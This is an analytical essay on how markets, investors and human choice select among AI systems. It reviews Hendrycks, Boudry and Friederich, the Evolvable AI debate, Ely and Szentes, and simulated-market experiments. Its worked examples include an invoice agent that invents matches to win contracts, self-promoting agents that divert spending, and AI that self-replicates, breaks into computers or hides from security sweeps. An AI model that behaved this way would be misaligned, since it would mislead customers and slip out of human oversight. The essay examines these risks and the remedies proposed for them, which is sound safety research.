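At the end of October, many Grok Bot subscribers found that they had used up their weekly allowance days early. On 1 November, Elon Musk replied to one of them on X that the "cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* treats this as an admission that he had deliberately cut the limits. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* (2026) reports that Grok's official account also attributed the change to high serving costs, but described a separate fault that had made many users' usage readings look too high. IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* notes that Musk's reply does not establish whether every reported jump in usage came from a cut in allowances. The company did reduce allowances because of cost, but nobody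 outside it knows by how much, and Musk gave no figures for cost or revenue.

A weekly allowance puts each subscriber's agent under a hard budget constraint. When the allowance runs out, the agent stops, however much money SpaceX has. The Grok Bot product has a softer constraint, because SpaceX can carry its losses for a while and ask investors for more money. Selection can therefore be stricter for individual agents than for the product. Subscribers whose agents stop four days early have a reason to drop the tasks that use the most tokens, even if the product is in no danger.

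### When owners stop paying

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making short videos with AI, in September 2025 and announced its closure six months later. The product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Distractify's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Its Video Generation App Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. Rahul M's *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (2026) reports that the closure also ended an agreement for Disney to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

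Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* relays a different explanation from the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that OpenAI closed the app to free computing power for its coding and business products, not because of the size of Sora's bills. The two explanations are compatible if the cost of a chip includes what it could have earned elsewhere. Suppose video brings in $1 more than it costs per chip-hour, and coding brings in $3 more. Video then meets the break-even condition, but if there are too few chips for both, each chip-hour used for video costs the company $2 in lost profit. We don't know whether Sora made or lost money, although its downloads had fallen sharply by the time it closed. It could have been profitable and still have been closed to free chips for more profitable products.

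Investors can supply money much faster than anyone can supply chips and data centres. Asher Spector, who co-founded a company that tries to make AI more efficient, told the *Journal* that if demand for agents grew a hundredfold, nobody could build a hundred times more computing capacity. Executives at Meta and OpenAI also expect data centres to become harder to build, after American voters backed moratoriums on them in November 2026. A well-funded company may therefore find it easier to cover a costly product's losses than to keep supplying it with chips.

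Cost can also lead a company to withdraw a model from one service but keep it in another. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model, from its API, the service through which developers build on its models. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it said did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5.

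Customers can sometimes persuade an owner to keep an old model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers within days because so many users objected. Some had grown attached to its manner and wrote about it as they might about a friend. OpenAI may have acted for commercial reasons as much as out of kindness, since subscribers who missed the model could cancel. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

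Retiring a model ends its deployment but need not destroy its weights, which are files that cost very little to store compared with running enough chips to serve the public. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring back the video model it had cut earlier in the year. A company can put a stored model back into service as soon as somebody will pay for the computing power. Economic selection has removed a stored model from use, since it earns nothing and attracts no users, but its owner decides whether the removal is permanent.

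### Forecasts in place of revenue

Outside funding lets loss-making systems survive longer, but their survival then depends on what investors expect them to earn later. According to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI tells its investors that future returns will make up for today's high development costs. A product with poor sales can keep its funding if its forecasts are good enough, while a product with modest but steady profits may fail to attract money for expansion.

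Inaccurate forecasts can help the forecaster. Suppose a product will lose $100 million a year for three years and then, if it succeeds, earn $200 million a year for five. Ignoring discounting, investors would spend $300 million for a chance at $1 billion, so they should fund the product if they think its chance of success is above 30 per cent. Suppose two companies are developing such products, each with a true chance of 20 per cent. The company that tells investors this gets nothing, while the one that convinces them the chance is 40 per cent gets three years of funding. Since the products are equally good, investors have selected for persuasiveness.

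A company has more room to persuade investors when little is known about what its AI system will earn. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* cites a Deutsche Bank analyst whose estimates of Muse's revenue in 2030 run from $2.4 billion to $36 billion. Analysts at Citi expect about $27 billion, while those at Bank of America expect Muse to use computing capacity without bringing in revenue until at least the end of 2027. Investors seem willing to wait. Meta's shares rose more than 4 per cent after the October results, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) quotes an analyst who said the market was now "rewarding it for having a compelling product story." Muse can't account for the whole rise, however, because Meta's total revenue also beat expectations.

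A test of current revenue would also be flawed, because it would remove every product that needs years of development, including those that would eventually have earned the most. Forecasts also rest on some evidence. Muse's investors can see how many people sign up and come back, and they can revise their estimates if the promised revenue does not arrive in 2027. Investors who are too easily persuaded lose money and have less to put into the next persuasive product. However, a product can last a long time before this correction comes.

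Funding of this kind depends on the patience of investors and managers, so it doesn't necessarily favour patient AI systems. Meta may be willing to lose money on Muse now to make profits in 2030, but the agent's job is to find somebody a pair of shoes the same day. Investors could fund a system with a long-horizon objective for the same reasons, or they could just as well refuse to.

### When the money runs out

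One could object that soft budgets only slow selection down, without changing which systems survive. No investor will cover losses forever, and once the funding stops, a system has to cover its own costs or close.

A subsidised company can push a more efficient competitor into selling at a loss. Suppose two companies each do 1,000 jobs a month. The efficient one spends $1.70 a job and has $2,000 in savings. The other spends $2 a job and has $6,000 from investors. If the subsidised company cuts its price to $1.50, the efficient one has to match it or lose its customers.

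| | Efficient company | Subsidised company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per job | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Loss per month | $200 | $500 |
| Money at the start | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Time until ruin | 10 months | 12 months |

The efficient company closes after ten months. Its rival has $1,000 left, takes over the closed company's customers and raises the price to $2.20. It then makes a profit of 20 cents a job and no longer needs investors.

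The outcome depends on when the money arrives as well as how much there is. If the investors had paid $4,500 at the start and the other $1,500 after ten months, the subsidised company would have run out of money after nine months. The efficient company would have survived with $200 to spare, although the investors had promised the same total.

But a price of $2.20 invites new competitors, since anyone who can do the job for $1.70 could undercut it. With simple agents this could happen within days, because the owner of the failed company still has its prompt and can start again or sell the prompt. A company that drove out such rivals might never recover what it had spent. Entry is much harder where a newcomer has to train a leading model and find the chips to run it. It is also harder where customers want to be where everyone else is. Zuckerberg has said that Meta is not charging everyone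 for Muse partly because it wants to build a network of people and businesses, which it expects to become more valuable as more of them join. If he is right, a cheaper agent that arrives in 2029 will have to compete with the network as well as with Muse.

According to Reporter.gr, OpenAI recently cut its prices to win customers from Anthropic and to respond to cheaper Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The cuts may partly reflect falling costs, so they do not prove that OpenAI is selling below cost to drive out rivals. If it were, the strategy could work against a company that needs revenue to train its next model. It would work less well against open-weight models, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded even if the developer went bankrupt.

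Many companies can also lose access to funding at the same time. TechRadar reports that technology shares fell sharply in the autumn as investors worried about whether AI would make money. In a longer slump, a company that had just raised two years of funding could wait for investors to return, while an equally good one that was about to ask for money might have to close. OpenAI, unlike an agent with $90 in its wallet, has some choice about when to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (2026) reports that a new round of private funding could let the company delay the sale by another quarter or two.

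## Whether human choice among AI systems works like natural selection

People can decide whether an AI system stays in use. For example, Meta pays for Muse, OpenAI closed Sora, and Andon Labs covers the rent of a shop with hardly any sales. Natural selection involves no such decision. A lion that catches the slowest gazelle has no plan for the next generation. Some researchers think this difference matters little, and that competition will favour the same traits in AI systems as in animals. Others think human choice changes the outcome, as it did when people began to breed wolves.

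An ordinary purchase can test their arguments. A wholesaler wants an AI agent to match 1,000 invoices a month to its bank records. One agent investigates every invoice that has no obvious match. Another makes up plausible matches for the 20 hardest, which saves enough inference to cut its price by 10 per cent. The wholesaler sees both prices and two complete ledgers, but not how the agents found their matches, so it picks the cheaper agent, which guesses.

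### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023) makes the best-known case for the first view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, and he starts with competition between companies. Suppose a company has used an AI for a year to write advertisements from detailed instructions. To save time, it starts asking for whole campaigns, then stops checking the results, and eventually gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire people. Hendrycks expects companies that refuse to delegate this much to lose to those that do.

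Competition may also weaken the rules that people give their agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it, so it will do better whenever a profitable crime is possible, even if that is rare.

His next premise is that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. They vary, since an army, a bank and a student want different things from them, and some designs spread faster than others. Most AI systems do not reproduce, but Hendrycks points out that heredity only requires later systems to resemble earlier ones, as they do whenever developers reuse a design or imitate a rival. For example, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

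These conditions are so easy to meet that we can't infer much from them about how strong selection will be. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks says the strength of selection depends on the amount of competition and variation, and he expects plenty of both. Soft budgets reduce competition, because a cheaper rival can't force Muse out as long as Meta is willing to pay for it.

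The last premise is that selection tends to favour selfish traits, and Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense. A selfish system behaves in ways that help its own information (its code, weights or instructions) to spread, often at the expense of others, and it needs no selfish motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no intentions, but it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word so widely that it covers an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

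The guessing agent is selfish in this sense because it keeps its contract by looking more useful than it is, which harms the wholesaler. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining influence among the traits that could spread. None of these requires a long-horizon objective. For example, an agent may be hard to switch off simply because its owner connected it to the payroll, and it would then outlast an agent without such connections.

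Animals do help one another, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not evolve to help people. Some animals help their relatives. The biologist's usual condition for such behaviour to spread is

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the one that gives it. Between full siblings r is a half, so help that costs 1 must bring a benefit of more than 2. An AI system has far more information in common with other AI systems than with any person, so kin selection would lead it to favour them over us. Animals also help those that can return the favour, but Hendrycks thinks people will have little to offer once AI systems are far more capable than they are.

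That last step concerns a distant situation. Today the wholesaler has the money and the agent's developer needs customers, so returning favours can still make useful agents spread, as long as the wholesaler can tell which ones are useful.

### The comparison with breeding

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may well meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as natural selection. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions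 are met, but they think it is crucial to the prediction. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in the broad sense and then predicts results known from blind selection.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is less Darwinian than the evolution of gazelles in at least three ways:

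- Companies copy good ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier products.
- Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, where biological evolution mostly makes small changes.
- People can partly foresee what a change will do, and they choose which systems to release.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last of these the most important. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard today's AI systems are domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed in the wild. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, just as some people have bred dogs to fight.

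A market is harder to compare with dog breeding because nobody chooses the overall result. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

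But an invented match in a ledger doesn't make the news the way a plane crash does, and the wholesaler will behave like a good breeder only if it finds out about the guessing. Suppose it checks 20 randomly chosen invoices a month. Since 2 per cent of the matches are false, it has about a one in three chance of catching at least one each month, and about a 91 per cent chance over six months. The guessing agent will probably lose its contract within half a year, but by then it may have won many other customers, and the careful agent may have run out of money.

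Boudry and Friederich admit that modern AI systems are opaque even to their engineers, but they point out that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still managed to breed for the traits they wanted, although now and then a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. This is a good reply where the trait eventually becomes apparent, as a potato's toxicity does when someone eats it.

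The wholesaler also differs from a breeder because it only wants its accounts done, whereas a breeder is choosing which animals will be parents. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people keep the animals they prefer and change the breed without meaning to. Much of the market for AI seems to belong in this category. Buyers' preferences shape later agents, but buyers can choose only on the basis of what they see.

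Control over reproduction may not be the best test of domestication. Cats mostly choose their own mates, as do most of the world's dogs, yet both live alongside people. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. They also reject the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control. If they are right, AI systems could be mild or harmful whether or not humans control their copying.

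*Real-World Robot Evolution* distinguishes human involvement in selection from human involvement in reproduction. An AI company that chooses and releases a new model controls both. An Automaton, the program from Conway Research that pays for its own copies, is meant to reproduce without anyone's approval. Customers still affect which lineages last by choosing whose services to buy, but they don't decide whether a successful Automaton copies itself.

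### The debate over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. *Evolvable AI* defines its subject as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without human control. It warns that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Life has gone through only seven or eight of these in almost four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

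Boudry responded in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), welcoming the distinction as close to the one he and Friederich had made. He and his critics agree that blind evolution of AI systems would be dangerous, but disagree about how near it is and how much breeding can protect us from it.

Müller and colleagues doubt that farm animals are a reassuring example, because people have selected animals and crops mainly for traits like fur, milk or the size of the corn, which do not affect who is in charge. People are likely to select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control. His example does show that ability can grow without any desire for power, but a chess program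 can only play chess. An agent that reads its owner's email and pays the owner's bills has many more ways to affect whether its owner keeps it.

The two sides also disagree about who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology." Boudry compares it to crop and dog breeding in the Middle Ages, which thousands of farmers and dog owners carried out without a central plan. He argues that selectors with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, making it less likely that all of them will end up selfish.

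This works for traits on which buyers differ. A dentist, a landlord and a wholesaler may want different accounts, but they would all rather pay less for a ledger that looks complete. The guessing agent can succeed with all of them, because having many buyers gives little protection if they all miss the same flaw.

Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a system leaves its developer. A company may select for obedience, and online platforms may then favour whichever versions attract the most attention. Boudry accepts this but blames the people involved, as one might blame tobacco companies for making cigarettes more addictive. But nobody needs to intend the harm. Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward an AI for true answers actually reward it for answers they believe are true. A developer who trains an agent on customers' ratings could end up with a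 guessing agent without wanting one.

In July, PNAS published Boudry's letter with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the original paper. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", the behaviour they can observe, and tests of that behaviour may miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million jobs. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the system ten million jobs, we should expect about ten catastrophic failures.

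Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* concedes that this is probably right, but replies that breeders also judged dogs by their appearance and behaviour. However, a dog can pass on a hidden fault to only a few puppies at a time, while a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy from the day of its release.

Müller and colleagues disagree more sharply with Boudry about deception. They think that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, could give AI systems power over people. Boudry replies that deception in biology serves the deceiver's interest, as when a moth with false markings survives to leave more offspring. He argues that a language model has no such interest, since its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not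 whole systems facing survival pressures."

That may be true of a single conversation, but it is false of the guessing agent. Its contract lasts as long as the wholesaler believes the ledger, and the seller will start more copies of whichever agent keeps its contracts. How widely the agent spreads therefore depends on misleading buyers, even if nothing inside it resembles a wish to survive. Boudry is more convincing when he says that developers select against deception once they notice it. This reduces the number of deceptive systems overall but does not affect deception that nobody notices.

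Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do it. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Without inherited differences that affect how fast copies spread, copying only makes more of the same system. Boudry himself thinks that somebody will probably release self-replicating AI into the wild at some point, by accident or on purpose.

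Trying to remove an AI system that copies itself could make it harder to remove. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller and colleagues, compares this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million ordinary copies and 100 well-hidden ones are running, and each sweep by security teams removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones. If no new copies were made between sweeps, about one ordinary copy and 12 hidden ones would remain after three sweeps.

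| | Ordinary copies | Well-hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| After one sweep | 10,000 | 50 |
| After two sweeps | 100 | 25 |
| After three sweeps | 1 | 12 or 13 |

The sweeps remove almost everything, but nearly all the survivors are now hard to find. If they can copy themselves faster than the next sweep removes them, their numbers will recover. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but notes as an exception that our ancestors hunted several species of large animal to extinction. Still, he thinks any escaped AI would have to compete with AI that remains on our side.

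Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, as when excessive fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more coal and gas. He still supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### When machines favour machines

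Hendrycks argues largely from examples in biology and the history of technology. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2023) use economics to analyse a similar danger in a competitive market. In their account, the danger does not depend on any system escaping human control, because firms choose their machines throughout.

They assume that many separate firms make everything in the economy and that each tries to maximise its profit. Firms use AI to automate parts of production. Some of their output is more AI, which existing AI helps to make and promote. This creates a feedback loop in which the AI systems in use now affect how many there will be later, and of what kind.

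In Ely and Szentes's model, aligned machines, which produce efficiently, compete with self-promoting machines, which are programmed to distort production in favour of machines. If firms can see exactly what each machine does, competition can work in the usual way, since a profit-maximising firm has no reason to keep a machine that wastes its money. But Ely and Szentes find that if transparency is any less than perfect, self-promoting machines destabilise every efficient allocation, meaning any division of resources that wastes nothing. The only stable outcome of competition then leaves people with catastrophically little to consume.

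An example with invented figures shows how this might happen. A bakery uses a self-promoting AI agent to plan its spending. The agent spends an extra £200 a month on AI services that bring in only £150, so the bakery loses £50 a month. The bakery's profits typically vary by about £500 from month to month for other reasons, such as the weather. If the owner compared her accounts with those of a similar bakery that used an aligned agent, she would need about 800 months of figures, or 67 years, to be reasonably sure of the difference.

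The AI industry receives an extra £200 a month from every bakery like hers. If it spends some of that money marketing the self-promoting agent, more bakeries will adopt it. Once most of them use it, comparing accounts with neighbours becomes even less helpful, because they are wasting money too. A new version that diverts £250 then looks almost normal and brings in still more for the industry. Small losses like these can add up until the economy produces very little for people, even though it produces a great deal for machines.

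The example also suggests what could stop the process. If the extra money went on flowers instead of AI, the bakery would waste just as much, but the waste would not help the agent spread. Pooling information would also help, because 800 pairs of bakeries that shared their accounts could detect the £50 loss after one month.

Ely and Szentes's result describes where competition settles, not how long the economy would take to get there. It also depends on somebody having made a self-promoting machine, on purpose or by accident. But it considerably weakens the comparison with breeding. Every firm in their model economy selects its machines for profit, as a breeder selects cows for milk, and people end up with almost nothing. This can happen because firms can't see the harmful trait and the trait helps to pay for its own spread.

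This account does not require a machine to be patient or to care about the distant future. The bakery agent's only peculiarity might be a rule that overrates AI services. An observer watching such agents take over an economy might still conclude they had planned it, much as Alchian's onlooker might credit the surviving travellers with foresight.

### What each remedy would change

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues think humans should keep complete, centralised control over the copying of AI systems. *Robot Evolution* suggests something similar for physical machines. Only a few central facilities could build a robot's offspring, staff could test each new robot before releasing it, and a kill switch could stop all reproduction. Copying software would be much harder to control, since anyone can copy the weights of an open model in an afternoon. Complete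 control would probably require ending open-weight releases.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They propose assessing five properties: whether the system can start copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, whether it can change them, whether something such as market performance selects among the variants, and whether it has access to the outside world. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each system's ancestry and show beforehand that people can shut the system down. Developers could not release agents that rent their own servers or deploy themselves without supervision.

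Hendrycks would combine better training objectives, internal checks that work like a conscience, and institutions to restrain selfish systems, including a coalition of AI agents that polices the others. He also thinks unprecedented global coordination could reduce the competition that drives the process.

The proposals attack different premises, and only some of them would help the wholesaler.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Effect on the wholesaler's purchase |
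|---|---|---|
| Human control over copying (Müller and colleagues) | AI systems can spread without human approval | None if the seller's staff make the copies |
| Records of ancestry (Rana and Singh) | Faults pass unnoticed from one version to the next | Helps the seller to find other agents with the same fault |
| Transparency (Ely and Szentes) | Buyers can't tell good systems from harmful ones | Exposes the invented matches |
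| Safety rules and liability (Boudry and Friederich) | Selfish behaviour pays | Makes guessing expensive once someone discovers it |
| Global coordination (Hendrycks) | Competition forces companies to give up control | Reduces the pressure to cut corners, perhaps at a higher price |

The wholesaler could also check 100 invoices a month instead of 20, which would raise its chance of catching a false match in the first month from one in three to almost nine in ten. Rana and Singh want independent logs of what agents do with high-risk tools. With such a log, the wholesaler could discover on the first day that the invoice agent was guessing, if the log contained no bank record lookups for some of the invoices the agent claimed to have matched.

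## What simulated markets select for when losing agents are removed

Hendrycks and his critics argue mostly from animals, dog breeds and the history of technology. Pilgrim and colleagues instead tested language models, in the small arithmetic market where reworded copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones. Every round, all twenty agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They ran each version of the market ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

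### What the two markets produced

In the accuracy market, a right answer earns 100 and a wrong one loses 400 after the fine. If an agent is right a fraction a of the time, its expected profit per round is

100 − 500 × (1 − a)

which comes to zero at an accuracy of 80 per cent. The agents began at 37 per cent, where the expected loss is 215 a round. In the token market, any answer earns 100 and each token costs 1, so an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The agents began at about 309, a loss of 209 a round. With a starting balance of 1,000, the typical founder was therefore about five rounds from ruin in either market.

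| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral (random removal) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets started with the same kind of population but produced opposite kinds of agent. Each of the ten token-market runs finished at or below every accuracy-market run on both measures.

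By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market made about 70 a round, while the average agent in the token market used 160 tokens and lost about 60. Over 25 rounds, selection had almost halved the number of tokens used per answer, but the token market's population as a whole still ran at a loss. About two agents went bankrupt per round over the course of a run. The average includes newcomers with freshly reworded prompts, so some of the older agents were probably solvent. More rounds might have brought the average below the break-even point of 100 tokens, or it might have levelled off above that, since an agent has to spend some tokens just to submit its number.

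By then, nine in ten answers were wrong, and the token market paid for all of them. A sensible customer would do that only if they didn't know the answers were wrong, as happened to the wholesaler whose invoice agent guessed. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do worse where customers verify the work, but note that customers in some fields can't or don't.

One possible next experiment is a market that prices both errors and tokens. At the prices above, no agent would last long in it. The average agent from the end of the accuracy market would lose 373 a round, and the average agent from the end of the token market would lose 510. If tokens cost 0.15 each instead of 1, the accuracy-market agent would earn about 4 a round and the token-market agent would lose 374. Which agents survive depends heavily on the relative prices of errors and tokens, even when the agents and the task stay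 the same.

### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for errors

The model multiplies five-digit numbers by writing out the steps, which uses tokens. A prompt that suppresses these steps saves money but also removes the model's means of getting the right answer. Selection on either accuracy or token use therefore also changes the other. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between the two was 0.82. It was nearly as strong (0.78) in the neutral version, where earnings played no part, so it comes from the model and not from the market.

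Biologists have a standard way to write this down, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. For these two traits it becomes:

change in accuracy = V × (selection on accuracy) + C × (selection on token use)

V is the amount of inherited variation in accuracy, and C measures how strongly inherited accuracy and token use vary together. In the token market, there is no direct selection on accuracy. But C is positive, so agents that inherit higher accuracy also tend to inherit higher token use. Because selection on token use is negative, accuracy falls too.

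Patience could spread in the same way, even if no one paid for it, if it happened to accompany a trait that customers pay for. The experiment did not measure patience, so it shows only that the mechanism works for one pair of traits. That pair was also a fairly obvious choice, because researchers already knew that models do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning.

The agents could not have been strategising. They were not told the prices or that an agent could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback on their answers and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that reworded the prompts did not know which market it was serving. Even so, the surviving prompts read as though somebody had worked out the payment rule, as Alchian's argument would predict. Late agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those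 in the accuracy market had ones like "Double-check your calculations".

### What copying changes without selection

In the neutral version, where agents are removed at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This rise is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for the study's twelve statistical tests, which raised the p-value from 0.039 to 0.117. But ten runs is a small sample, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that the rewording itself made prompts more elaborate.

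If so, the neutral version is a better baseline than the first round. Against that baseline, selection raised accuracy in the accuracy market by 27 percentage points, compared with 57 when measured from the first round. In the token market, it lowered accuracy by 57 points rather than 27, because it also had to counteract the habit of elaboration. Token use in the accuracy market ended only slightly above the neutral level, and the difference could easily be chance, so the rise since the first round can't be attributed to selection.

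Random removal alone also eliminates most founding lines. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants. The accuracy market kept slightly fewer lines, 5.1 on average, although it removed agents far less often. In eight out of ten runs of the token market, all the survivors descended from a single founder.

A population of agents with one ancestor may be fragile. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which rewards determine which copies of an agent multiply, and it treats all the copies as one lineage. Each copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct, and the share of copies making each choice determines how fast the lineage grows and whether it dies out. If every copy makes the same choice and users start to reward only the other, the whole lineage can fail at once.

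An earlier experiment shows how hard it is to interpret simulated evolution without a neutral version for comparison. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which a donor gave up some of its resources and the recipient got double that amount. Donors saw how the recipient had treated its last partner, so generosity was a small investment that might bring gifts later. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Receiving in the final round left an agent richer, so each generation played the game twice with the roles swapped to keep this advantage from deciding who survived.

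Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and wealthier in three of five runs. GPT-4o's agents became slightly poorer in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations, which suggests selection. But Claude's newcomers also tended to give more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers gave less. If newcomers give more than the survivors they learn from, generosity will rise even if survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say that a proper test would compare newcomers' strategies against a fixed population.

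Their experiment also differs from the arithmetic market in two other ways. The agents know that the best-performing half will survive, so they can plan for it. The experiment also removes half of them however rich everyone has become, so it tests growth rather than solvency.

### Side effects of competing for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, discarded losing messages instead of losing agents. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The results for that variant, with the same model and method in each row, were:

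| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading or false messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned it. Such details help to sell a product whether or not they are true, so winning approval and inventing details can also be correlated traits. Training did make at least Llama's sales pitches more persuasive. Human judges preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

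The harms were smaller than the abstract suggests. Its 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in Qwen's posts, and Llama's posts became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, so at least in that case the extra misrepresentation did not bring success. The changes are also measured against an untrained model. Training on a random selection of the model's own messages would have provided a neutral baseline, showing how much of the change came from pleasing the audience and how much from training a model on its own writing.

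### Agents that lose but leave no descendants

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a market with more of the features of a real one, including something to invest in. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for work or trains. A training session moves its skill a tenth of the way to the maximum, for example from 0.5 to 0.55. Clients can't see skill, so they go by price and by a public reputation that follows past performance, and score each bid roughly as:

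reputation^0.6 ÷ price^0.4

Halving a bid therefore helps as much as having a reputation 59 per cent higher.

Eight language models competed against two simple fixed rules. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest market share, 15.0 per cent, with winning bids that averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget. It trained in only 2.9 per cent of rounds. GPT-5 came next with 14.2 per cent and trained even less. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13 per cent of rounds and took a 10.9 per cent share, while Llama 4 Maverick never trained and took 3.7 per cent. A little investment in training seems to have been enough to win a large share, but the models differ in too many ways to show that training less increased a model's earnings.

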